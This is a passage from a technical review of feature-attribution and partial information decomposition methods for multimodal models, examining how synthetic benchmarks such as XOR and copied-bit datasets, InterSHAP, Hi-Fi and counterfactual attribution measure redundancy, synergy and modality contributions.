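This answer correctly identifies the effect as synergy, but its size needs careful interpretation. The three synergy values add up to 1.5, three times the total reduction in loss, because each bit gets full credit for the same effect. The bits of a two-bit XOR also get (0, 0, ½), so the profile alone does not show how many inputs interact. The value also depends on the order of averaging. If the method averaged the outputs before calculating the loss, L would be (½ − y)² = ¼ and S would be ¼ instead of ½. So ½ is not an absolute true value that the Shapley interaction index underestimates at ±¼, contrary to what Aghilar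 and colleagues suggest.

The copied bit shows that these parts are not the parts of PID. Suppose that both inputs equal the label and that the model outputs their average. At the input (1,1), with each missing bit replaced independently by 0 or 1, the losses are

L(none) = ¼ · 1 + ½ · ¼ + ¼ · 0 = 0.375

L(X1) = L(X2) = ½ · 0 + ½ · ¼ = 0.125

L(X1,X2) = 0

Adding X1 alone gains 0.25, and adding it when X2 is present gains 0.125, so U = 0.125, R = 0.125 and S = 0. PID gives this dataset 1 bit of redundancy and no unique or synergistic information. The next table compares three models that all predict the copied bit perfectly.

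| Model | X1: U, R, S | X2: U, R, S |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs X1 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Outputs the average | 0.125, 0.125, 0 | 0.125, 0.125, 0 |
| Outputs X1 AND X2 | 0.25, 0, 0.25 | 0.25, 0, 0.25 |

These differences are appropriate for a method that explains models, but a benchmark cannot use the data's PID values as its answer key. The results also depend on how features are masked. If the replacement values come from a real example, the two missing bits are equal, and R for the averaging model rises from 0.125 to 0.25.

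### Retraining and the link to information

The averaging model has a unique part because the model stays fixed. When X2 is present and X1 is random, the model still averages the two, so restoring X1 improves its predictions. A model trained on X2 alone would already be perfect. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues, 2024) introduced the original Hi-Fi, which does train a new model for each set of inputs. On the copied bit, this version gives U = 0 and R = 0.25, the whole variance of the label.

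They tested it on a sum with four kinds of term:

Y = a1 + b1 + c + d1·d2 + noise

The model receives c, d1 and d2, but not a1 or b1. It gets a2 and a3 in place of a1, and b2 and b3 in place of b1. In each pair, the two variables have correlations of 0.5 and 0.3 with the variable they replace. The pairs differ only in that the correlation between a2 and a3 is −0.5, while the correlation between b2 and b3 is 0.5. All the variables have variance 1, so the correct parts follow from the ordinary regression formulas.

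| Input | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| a2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.31 |
| a3 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.31 |
| b2 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0 |
| b3 | 0.003 | 0.09 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| d1 and d2, each | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues report this pattern, with a2 and a3 synergistic, b2 and b3 redundant, c unique, and d1 and d2 purely synergistic. They point out that the two synergistic pairs differ, because the product d1·d2 requires a joint term, while a linear model can use a2 and a3, whose synergy comes only from their correlation. A positive S is therefore not evidence of an interaction, even in this design.

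Replacing the reduction in error with conditional mutual information turns Hi-Fi into a form of PID. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, prove that, for two inputs, it has the smallest redundancy and synergy and the largest uniqueness of any decomposition with non-negative parts. Its redundancy and synergy are

R = max(0, C), S = max(0, −C)

where C = I(X1;Y) + I(X2;Y) − I(X1,X2;Y). The table compares it with BROJA on datasets from earlier sections, in bits. The last dataset is the one described earlier that combines a common bit, two private bits and an XOR.

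| Dataset | BROJA: R, U1, U2, S | Information-based Hi-Fi: R, U1, U2, S |
|---|---|---|
| Copied bit | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| XOR | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| AND | 0.31, 0, 0, 0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0.31, 0.19 |
| A + B > 0 | 0.28, 0, 0, 0.72 | 0, 0.28, 0.28, 0.44 |
| Common bit, private bits and XOR | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 2, 2, 0 |

In the last row, redundancy and synergy cancel, and Hi-Fi counts both as unique. Every version of Hi-Fi has this limitation when there are only two inputs, because each input has two gains, one alone and one with the other input present. The smaller gain is U, so R and S cannot both be positive. Hi-Fi would therefore be unable to report both redundancy and synergy on a two-modality benchmark that mixes them if it treated each modality as one input.

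### Additive scores again

A sum of independent inputs is a useful test of whether S measures interactions. Let A and B be independent standard normal variables, and let both the target and the model's output be A + B. If the losses are averages over the whole dataset, then L is 4 with neither input, 2 with one and 0 with both. Adding either input lowers L by 2 whether or not the other is present, so U = 2 for each input and R = S = 0. These values fit an additive model better than those from BROJA, under which a sum has both redundancy and synergy.

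For single examples, however, squared loss creates both.

| A | B | U for A | R for A | S for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the second row, the two terms cancel and the target is 0. With both inputs masked, the average output is also 0, and restoring A alone moves the output away from the target. The terms cancel only when both inputs are present, so the method reports synergy for a model that has no joint term. Aghilar and colleagues use a separate set of losses for each input in their main experiments, so this could affect their results on continuous data.

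Thresholding the sum adds synergy. If the output is 1 when A + B > 0 and 0 otherwise, the dataset-wide losses are ½, ⅓ and 0, so U = ⅙ and S = ⅙ for each input.

### What "411 times" compares

Aghilar and colleagues trained two-layer networks on three artificial tables, using five random seeds for each. The first table contains the three parity bits and an irrelevant fourth input, the second combines XOR and AND, and the third has eight continuous inputs. In the abstract, they report "up to 411× larger interaction-magnitude recovery ratios" than existing pair scores achieve.

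The ratio needs two further quantities, which Stochastic Hi-Fi calculates for each pair of inputs. For every set C of the other inputs, it measures how much more the pair reduces the loss together than the sum of their separate reductions. The pair's synergy, S12 for inputs 1 and 2, is the largest positive value of this difference. Its redundancy, R12, is the size of the largest negative one. The ratio is then

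(|U| + |S12| + |R12|) / |pair score|

| Method compared | Parity | XOR and AND |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 411 | 111 |
| Faith-SHAP | 412 | 111 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 320 | 103 |
| H-Sets | 108 | not tested |
| Higher-Order Integrated Gradients | 20 | not tested |
| T-NID | 14 | not tested |

A ratio of 411 means that the numbers from Stochastic Hi-Fi were 411 times as large, not that they were more accurate. A method that correctly gave each pair zero and the triple ½ would have an infinite ratio, and so would appear to be the worst.

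The value also conflicts with the theorem. For exact parity, U is 0, S12 is ½ and R12 is 0, while the Shapley interaction index is ±¼, so the ratio should be 2. The pair scores in the experiment must therefore have been far smaller than ¼. Averaging signed scores over examples could have caused this, since +¼ and −¼ cancel. So could including pairs with the irrelevant input, whose near-zero scores make the ratio very large.

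The significance test of whether |S12 + R12| exceeds the pair score adds little. The Shapley interaction index is a weighted average of the pair's interactions over all contexts, whereas S12 and R12 are the extremes. For outputs of exactly 0 or 1, the extremes cannot be smaller than the average, so the result is almost guaranteed. The reported p-value, 9.31 × 10⁻¹⁰, is 2⁻³⁰, the smallest possible with 30 comparisons. Five seeds and all six pairs of the four inputs would give 30. If these were the comparisons, Stochastic Hi-Fi had the larger value every time, even for the three pairs where the correct value is zero.

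### Recovering known roles

The eight-input table is a more informative test because it compares the estimates with the design. Inputs 1 and 2 are redundant, 3 and 4 are synergistic, 5 is unique, and 6, 7 and 8 form a synergistic triple. Aghilar and colleagues coded each role as 0 or 1 and correlated it with their estimates. Rank correlations cannot reach 1 because many inputs share the same role. The last column gives the highest possible correlation if no two estimates are equal.

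| Estimate | Correlation | Rank correlation | Highest possible rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| U of each input | 0.978 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| S of each input | 0.846 | 0.800 | 0.845 |
| R of each input | 0.185 | 0.252 | 0.756 |
| Synergy of each pair | 0.912 | 0.548 | 0.607 |
| Redundancy of each pair | 0.261 | 0.269 | 0.322 |

The method clearly recovers uniqueness. The rank correlation was 0.577 in every seed, which means that input 5 always had the highest U. The synergy estimates are also close to the design. The main text presents only the correlations for U and pair synergy, both above the 0.9 threshold that Aghilar and colleagues set in advance.

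The redundancy results, in the appendix, are much weaker. For single inputs, the rank correlation is a third of the maximum, which shared roles do not explain. For pairs, the rank correlation of 0.269 implies that the truly redundant pair ranked about third out of 28 on average, so the order was nearly right. The low ordinary correlation indicates that other pairs also received large redundancy values.

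The ground-truth values may be part of the problem. As with the copied bit, a network can rely on either redundant input or both, and the correct R depends on which it uses. That would fit the large variation in the correlation for R, which had a standard deviation of 0.464 across seeds. The squared-loss effect described above could also produce redundancy in unrelated inputs. Checking which redundant inputs each network used would help distinguish these explanations.

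The results also depend on the background distribution. When Aghilar and colleagues switched between two background distributions, the estimates for the eight-input table changed by an average of 0.026 for U, 0.184 for R and 0.190 for S. They recommend reporting the background distribution as part of the definition of the result.

One sampling technique is meant to reduce noise by using the same background values for the four losses in each interaction. It reduced the variance of the estimates by a factor of 3.58 on the eight-input table but increased it slightly on parity.

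### A contribution score based on uniqueness

Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, use PID to calculate what percentage each modality contributes to a model. They take the model's internal representations of the text and image as X1 and X2, and its output representation as Y. After grouping similar values into clusters, an iterative procedure finds the distribution q that determines the BROJA values. The contribution of modality 1 is

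C1 = U1 / (U1 + U2)

and C2 is the rest. Amit and colleagues describe this as the first contribution metric to capture both separate and interactional effects. But R and S do not appear in the formula, so a change in synergy alone cannot affect the result.

Their first experiment uses five bitwise datasets: AND, XOR, the copied bit, a label equal to X1, and a label equal to X2. They report that the estimated PID values are consistent with theory. However, they describe AND as having little redundancy and some unique information, whereas BROJA gives it no unique information. The experiment checks the four PID values but not the contribution score, which would be zero divided by zero on AND, XOR and the copied bit because U1 and U2 are both zero.

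The second experiment tests the score itself. X1 and X2 are independent standard normal variables, and five rules produce Y. Amit and colleagues expected X1 and X2 to contribute equally when Y is their sum or product, and X2 to contribute more when it has more weight. They report that the score behaved this way. The next table gives the exact BROJA values, in bits, before clustering.

| Rule for Y | R | U1 | U2 | Exact C1 and C2 | Reported |
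|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 + X2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | undefined | about 50% each |
| X1 · X2 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 | undefined | about 50% each |
| X1 + 10·X2 | 0.007 | 0 | 3.32 | 0% and 100% | more for X2 |
| X1 + 100·X2 | 0.00007 | 0 | 6.64 | 0% and 100% | more for X2 |
| X2 | 0 | 0 | unlimited | 0% and 100% | more for X2 |

When the inputs and target are jointly normal, the weaker input has no unique information under BROJA, a result that Van Santen and colleagues restate. This explains the zeros for the weighted sums. With equal weights, neither input has unique information, which is also true of the product, as shown earlier.

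The 50% scores must therefore come from clustering or numerical error. If two small errors are about the same size, dividing one by their sum gives about 50%, which looks like the expected answer but contains no information about how the modalities contribute. For sums, the exact score also cannot measure degrees of influence, because it is undefined at equal weights and 100% for the stronger input at any other weights, even 1 and 1.01. Clustering can make this change more gradual, and Van Santen and colleagues note that the Gaussian result does not carry over exactly to discretised data.

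Four of the five rules contain BROJA synergy. Without noise, both inputs together determine a continuous Y exactly, so the synergy is infinite until clustering makes it finite. Only the product needs a joint term, but the score was about 50% for both the product and the plain sum, so the experiment provides no evidence that the score can distinguish interaction from addition.

Amit and colleagues' examples from a real model, PaliGemma, contain another discrepancy. For the question "Who is wearing the dress?", they list U1 = 0.277 for text and U2 = 0.857 for the image. Their formula gives text a contribution of 24%, but they list 57%. Three other examples do not match either, so the published percentages may come from a different calculation.

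## What a passed test shows about a method

The datasets described so far differ in how reliable their answer keys are and in whether anyone has tested a method on the labelling rule itself or only on trained models. The table compares them.

| Construction | Labelling rule | R, U and S | One modality at chance on the synergy task? | What the study examines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, gates | XOR, AND or OR of two bits | exact (AND and OR under BROJA) | yes, for XOR | data |
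| Liang and colleagues, latent vectors | thresholded average | assigned from model accuracy | no, about 67% by calculation | data and trained models |
| Wenderoth and colleagues, SUM | thresholded sum | synergy only ranked | no | trained network |
| Wenderoth and colleagues, HD-XOR | XOR of two hidden bits | exact apart from noise | yes | oracle and trained network |
| Hessel and Lee | sign of the dot product of two hidden vectors | exact | yes | trained models |
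| Ma and Yu | weighted sum that includes a product | assigned through weights | no, each factor reveals the product's likely size | trained regression model |
| Kontras and colleagues | one rule per example | exact in the mixtures tested | yes | trained networks |
| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues | sign of a product, plus direct cues | exact for heart and brain features only | yes, for those features | trained models |
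| Dufumier and colleagues | whether a texture matches a colour | exact | yes | trained representations |
| Varshneya and colleagues | XOR of two markers | exact if each marker occurs half of the time | yes, on the same condition | trained network |
| Malafaia and colleagues | XOR of an image feature and a table feature | exact | yes | trained network |
| Aghilar and colleagues | parity of three bits | exact | yes | oracle in the proof, trained networks in the experiments |

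Most of the exact keys come from XOR or similar rules. Hessel and Lee's data also belong in this group. The hidden vectors point in random directions, and reversing either one reverses the label, so neither alone helps predict the label.

### Two accurate models of the copied bit

Even an exact answer key for the data does not determine how a model works. When both inputs carry the same bit, for example, a model that averages them and one that computes their AND are both always right. If masking replaces each missing bit independently with 0 or 1, their outputs at (1,1) are as follows.

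| Model | v(none) | v(1) and v(2) | v(1,2) | Separate effect of each input | Interaction | Local interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | ½ | ¾ | 1 | ¼ | 0 | 0% |
| AND | ¼ | ½ | 1 | ¼ | ¼ | 33% |

Each model's share is its local InterSHAP score, which for AND is ¼ ÷ ¾ = ⅓. Neither model's share changes at (0,0). Both shares are correct, since only the AND model has a joint term. The two models differ only on the inputs (0,1) and (1,0), which masking creates but the dataset does not contain.

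Averaging over the dataset can change the result for the AND model. If v is the probability of the predicted class, the interaction is ¼ at (1,1) and −¼ at (0,0), so the global InterSHAP score is 0%. If v is always the probability of label 1, the separate effects cancel instead and the score is 100%. Drawing replacements for both missing bits from the same real example also changes the result, raising v(none) for AND to ½ and the local share at (1,1) to 100%.

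### Why redundancy is hardest to score

XOR data contain all four combinations of the two input bits, so a model that is correct on all of them must compute XOR. When inputs are redundant because they are correlated, some combinations are rare or absent, and accuracy depends little or not at all on the model's output for them. Redundancy that comes from the labelling rule, as in AND with independent inputs, does not cause this problem.

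Redundant datasets lack the single rationale that *Unifying VXAI* requires for a test of fidelity, and networks do find different solutions. In Wenderoth and colleagues' experiments on redundant HD-XOR data, the network that joined the modalities at the input scored 38.6% on InterSHAP, and the one that joined them at an intermediate layer scored 47.2%. Both predicted the label well, with F1 scores of 97.4% and 92.4%. A third network, which joined the modalities just before the output, scored 1.1% on InterSHAP, but its F1 score was only 57.8%, so it had hardly learned the task.

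When Swift and colleagues adapted InterSHAP to survival models, they expected a score of 30 to 50% on redundant data and report that the result was within this range. This common-sense validation is unsound because redundant data don't always produce such scores. The earlier trained networks scored in a similar range, but a model that averages two copies of the same signal should score 0%.

Redundancy also makes it less clear what an attribution should measure. *MinShap* (2026) distinguishes how much a feature contributes to a prediction from whether the feature is still needed once the others are known. In the averaging model, each bit has a Shapley value of 0.25 at (1,1), yet a retrained model would need only one of them.

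### Fixing the model or checking it

An oracle function removes the uncertainty about what a model has learned. However, the XOR oracle of Wenderoth and colleagues receives the hidden bits, not the 200 noisy numbers given to the network. The near-perfect score on this oracle is therefore evidence that the formula and the masking work for two bits, but not that the method can handle high-dimensional inputs. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues note that tests on a fully specified function can be limited to methods that need only inputs and outputs. Methods that use a network's internal values need a network to explain, which is one reason to handcraft one, as *XAI-Units* does. A handcrafted network may still differ from one trained in the ordinary way.

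Another option is to train a model and check that it works as intended. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark for tables of numbers, derives its answer key from the labelling rule. It scores attributions only on examples that the trained network classifies correctly, which make up between 84% and 92% of those tested. This excludes obvious failures, but a network can classify an example correctly without following the labelling rule.

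A further problem arises in the benchmark's linear task, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each of three classes and chooses the class with the highest sum. The key for an example uses only one class's weights, so adding the same amount to a feature's weight in all three classes would change the key but leave every label the same. A feature with equal weights in all three classes never affects the label, yet it counts as important in the key. Even with unlimited training data, a network could not learn which of these keys to match.

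Changing the inputs is a stronger check. For the copied bit, the input (0,1) distinguishes the averaging model, which outputs ½, from the AND model, which outputs 0. In *Which Modality Decides?* (2026), Hasić, Wang and colleagues used a similar test on classifiers that read an image and a text. They planted shortcuts in the training data, such as a small marker in the corner of an image, and then paired the shortcut with evidence for a different class. They kept only the examples in which the prediction followed the shortcut, which were 83% of cases for the image marker, 77% for a line of text, and 97% for a hospital marker on medical images. In these examples the shortcut clearly decided the prediction, although the check does not measure its exact share.

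*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) avoids the need for exact shares by training pairs of models in which a feature is known to matter more to one model than to the other. A method passes if it attributes more importance to the feature in the model where it matters more. The same test would work for the copied bit, where the interaction should be larger in the AND model than in the averaging model.

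As shown earlier, masking that respects correlations gives every perfectly accurate model of the copied bit the same scores, including a local interaction share of 33%, so the dataset does provide an answer key for this kind of masking. However, these scores credit X2 even if the model uses only X1. This masking also requires the features' conditional distributions. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) points out that these can be computed exactly for synthetic data. For real data, they have to be estimated.

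### The choice of reference input

Any method that replaces inputs measures a difference from some reference, and the size of an interaction can depend heavily on that reference. For example, suppose a model multiplies two positive numbers, both equal to 8.

| Reference for each input | Separate effect of each input | Interaction | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 64 | 100% |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 33% |
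| 7 | 7 | 1 | 7% |

Every row uses the same model. A product is almost linear near the original input, so there is little interaction to detect when the reference is close to that input.

Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), a method by Hasić and colleagues, deliberately uses references close to the original input. It uses generative models to search for a similar image and text that change the predicted class. It then restores the original image, the original text, or both, and calculates each modality's separate effect and their interaction from the log-odds of the original prediction. This lets users inspect the edited input and see what changed the prediction.

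The comparison of CMA with other methods used artificial pairs, each combining an image of a coloured digit with a text containing an independently chosen number. One classifier had to predict the digit in the image, and another the number in the text. The table shows the average percentage shares for image, text and interaction.

| Method | Label from the image | Label from the text |
|---|---|---|
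| InterSHAP | 91.2, 1.8, 7.0 | 2.0, 91.9, 6.1 |
| CMA | 87.7, 4.9, 7.3 | 4.8, 88.5, 6.7 |
| KernelSHAP | 63.1, 36.9, not separated | 51.6, 48.4, not separated |
| MM-SHAP | 45.0, 55.0, not separated | 35.4, 64.6, not separated |
| SHAPE | 10.0, 2.2, 87.8 | 4.2, 91.6, 4.2 |

InterSHAP and CMA identified the correct dominant modality for all 100 inputs to each classifier. MM-SHAP did so for only 28% of the inputs to the image classifier, and KernelSHAP for 40% of the inputs to the text classifier.

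The test can distinguish good methods from bad ones, but it cannot show whether the text's share in the image classifier should be 1.8% or 4.9%. If the classifier's output depended on the image alone, changing the text would have no effect, and both methods would give the text and the interaction exactly 0%. The trained network must therefore respond slightly to the text, by an amount that depends on what the text is replaced with. SHAPE's 87.8% interaction is harder to explain, because the task needs only the image. Since SHAPE measures accuracy, the most likely explanation is that the classifier also failed to use the image when the text was missing.

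Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that how their scores should be interpreted depends on the references. They also applied CMA to a commercial model that answered questions about 47 dermatology cases. Interactions accounted for 28 to 38% of the attribution, but without a known answer or a comparison with other references, this share does not show how much the model combined the modalities.

### What counts as a modality

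PID has no reference input, but it depends on how the data are divided into two inputs. Liang and colleagues showed this with their two-cluster data, using the cluster as the label. They described each point first by its two coordinates and then by a length and an angle. Their angle runs only from 0 to 180 degrees, so it gives the line through the origin on which the point lies, and the sign of the length gives the side of the origin.

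With this version of polar coordinates, they found no redundancy and no information unique to the angle. When one cluster was directly above the other, almost all the information was unique to the length. The next table shows the results for clusters to the left and right of the origin.

| Quantities treated as X1 and X2 | Information about the cluster |
|---|---|
| Horizontal and vertical coordinates | all unique to the horizontal coordinate |
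| Signed length and angle of the line | all synergy |
| Ordinary distance and full 360-degree angle | nearly all unique to the angle, if the clusters are far apart |

The second row follows from symmetry. Reflecting a point from left to right keeps its signed length but moves it to the other cluster, so the length alone provides no information about the label. Reflecting the point through the origin keeps it on the same line through the origin but also moves it to the other cluster, so the angle alone provides no information either. The points and the total information are the same in every row.

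This is less of a problem when the modalities are a given image and a given text. Re-encoding one modality, without losing information or mixing it with the other, leaves the BROJA values unchanged but can change an attribution. In the multiplication example, subtracting 4 from each input before storing it, and adding 4 back inside the model, would turn a reference of 0 into one of 4. The interaction share would fall from 100% to 33%.

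### A low interaction score for brain-tumour models

The study by Swift and colleagues is a useful test of how far validation on XOR can support conclusions about real data. They studied 575 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, of whom 195 died during follow-up. For each patient, one encoder turned microscope images into 2,048 features, and another did the same for the activity of 12,778 genes. Four networks combined the two sets of features to predict survival. The C-index is the probability that a model puts two random patients in the right order of risk.

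| How the network combines the features | C-index | Images | Genes | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined at the input | 0.636 | 42.2% | 53.0% | 4.8% |
| Cross-attention | 0.814 | 43.2% | 53.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplication | 0.819 | 36.8% | 59.5% | 3.7% |
| Adjustable weighting | 0.807 | 43.7% | 51.8% | 4.5% |

Swift and colleagues conclude that the better models gained from adding up complementary signals, not from learning synergy. They also emphasise that the models with higher C-indices had equal or lower interaction scores. The correlation between the two rankings is −0.80, but with only four models, one in six random orderings would give a correlation at least as negative. The three better models have almost the same C-index, so the pattern depends mainly on the one weak model. That model's interaction score is also uncertain, because it was 4.8% in the main comparison but 1.05%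 in cross-validation, and Swift and colleagues do not explain the difference.

In a validation test on artificial survival data, the paper's version of InterSHAP gave 99.7% for XOR and less than 1% when only one modality mattered. These results suggest that the low scores on patient data are not due to a failure to detect interactions. But the formula printed in the paper cannot give 99.7% for XOR. It compares half of the interaction with the two full Shapley values, each of which already includes an equal amount of the interaction. For pure XOR, all three terms are equal and the score is 33%, so the software may use a different formula. If the patient scores do follow the printed formula and all effects have the same sign, 3 to 5% would be about 6 to 10% by the original definition, which is still low.

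XOR also tests the measure at the opposite end of the scale from the patient results. A more relevant test would use a score such as a + b + 0.1·a·b, where a and b are independent standard normal variables, because the correct interaction share for that score is about 4% when averages replace missing values.

Even a perfectly calibrated measure could not show that the images and genes contain little synergy. The networks trained on about 460 patients, and networks can fail to learn XOR even when they easily learn each feature. The encoders may also have removed the necessary information. Swift and colleagues suggest that independently trained encoders might absorb interactions before the features are combined. An encoder that sees only one modality cannot compute an interaction with the other, but it can discard a feature that is informative only in combination, as XOR features are. A direct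 check would be to plant an XOR signal in the patients' images and gene data, retrain the whole system and see whether the score rises.

Independent evidence partly agrees with the low score. Liang and colleagues applied their PID estimators to 479 patients with lower-grade glioma and found almost no synergy. The information unique to the genetic data was 0.06, and the other values were near zero. By these estimates the images held almost no information, yet images accounted for 37 to 44% of the networks' output in the survival study. The two results are compatible because the survival study also included 67 patients with glioblastoma, a more aggressive tumour, and because a modality can account for a large share of a model's output even if it adds little information about the outcome.

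### Higher scores on real classifiers

Most studies, unlike the survival study, apply InterSHAP to probabilities, where even an additive score can produce interactions. For a noisy sum of two independent, equally important normal terms, a model that outputs the true probabilities has the following global scores.

| Accuracy of the model | InterSHAP without any joint term in the underlying score |
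|---|---|
| 64% | 2% |
| 75% | 8% |
| 88% | 19% |

If the same models became so overconfident that they always output 0 or 1, the score would be 33% at every accuracy. Published scores on real data are often in this range. Wen and colleagues report that their training method raised InterSHAP from 5.3% to 9.3% on the humour dataset UR-FUNNY, and accuracy from 63.3% to 64.3%. Greater confidence could raise InterSHAP this much without any new interaction. They also estimate that PID synergy rose by 30%, but sums have BROJA synergy too, so this does not rule out greater confidence as the explanation.

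On one emotion-recognition task, the training method in *MSCR* raised InterSHAP from 5.2% to 10.3%. It also raised recovery, the joint model's accuracy where every single-modality predictor is wrong, from 5.9% to 10.0%. Recovery is a useful measure, but with more than two classes it can occur without an interaction between modalities. For example, a video model might give three emotions probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, while an audio model gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. If the second emotion is correct, both models are wrong, but averaging their probabilities gives the right answer. Comparing the joint model with the best additive model would exclude such cases.

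### Do rankings of methods carry over?

Some benchmarks outside the multimodal setting have tried to bring controlled tests closer to real data. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* shows how to convert real datasets into similar synthetic ones, which can reveal methods that perform worse when features are highly correlated. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, modify real datasets so that the important features are known. They found deficiencies in all three types of explanation they tested: saliency maps, rationales and attention. *AttributionLab* (2023), by contrast, uses entirely synthetic data and networks, and likens its role to a laboratory test before deployment.

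Failing under the simple, known conditions of these benchmarks is a good reason to reject a method. To find out whether the best method on synthetic data is also the best on real data, researchers need to test the same methods on both.

The shortcut experiments by Hasić and colleagues allow a small comparison of this kind. They planted shortcuts in artificial digits and in OpenI, a collection of chest X-rays with written reports, then tested the same methods on both. Six methods produced maps that could be compared with the location of the image shortcut. The score is the area shared by the map and the shortcut, divided by the total area they cover together.

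| Method | Artificial digits | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| CMA | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| MultiViz | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| MM-SHAP | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| EAGLE | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The order is identical, although most scores are much lower on the X-rays. For detecting which predictions relied on a shortcut, the rankings of seven methods correlate at 0.88. A good ranking on one task does not guarantee a good ranking on another. EAGLE, for example, came third at detecting reliance on shortcuts, behind CMA and InterSHAP, but fifth at locating the image shortcut on both datasets.

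This is encouraging evidence that rankings can hold when real images replace artificial ones. But the X-ray test started with only ten examples per group, both datasets used the same language model, and the shortcuts were small cues planted in one modality. To test synergy in a comparable way, researchers could plant an XOR between real images and real reports, confirm that the model had learned it, and compare the methods' rankings with those on HD-XOR.
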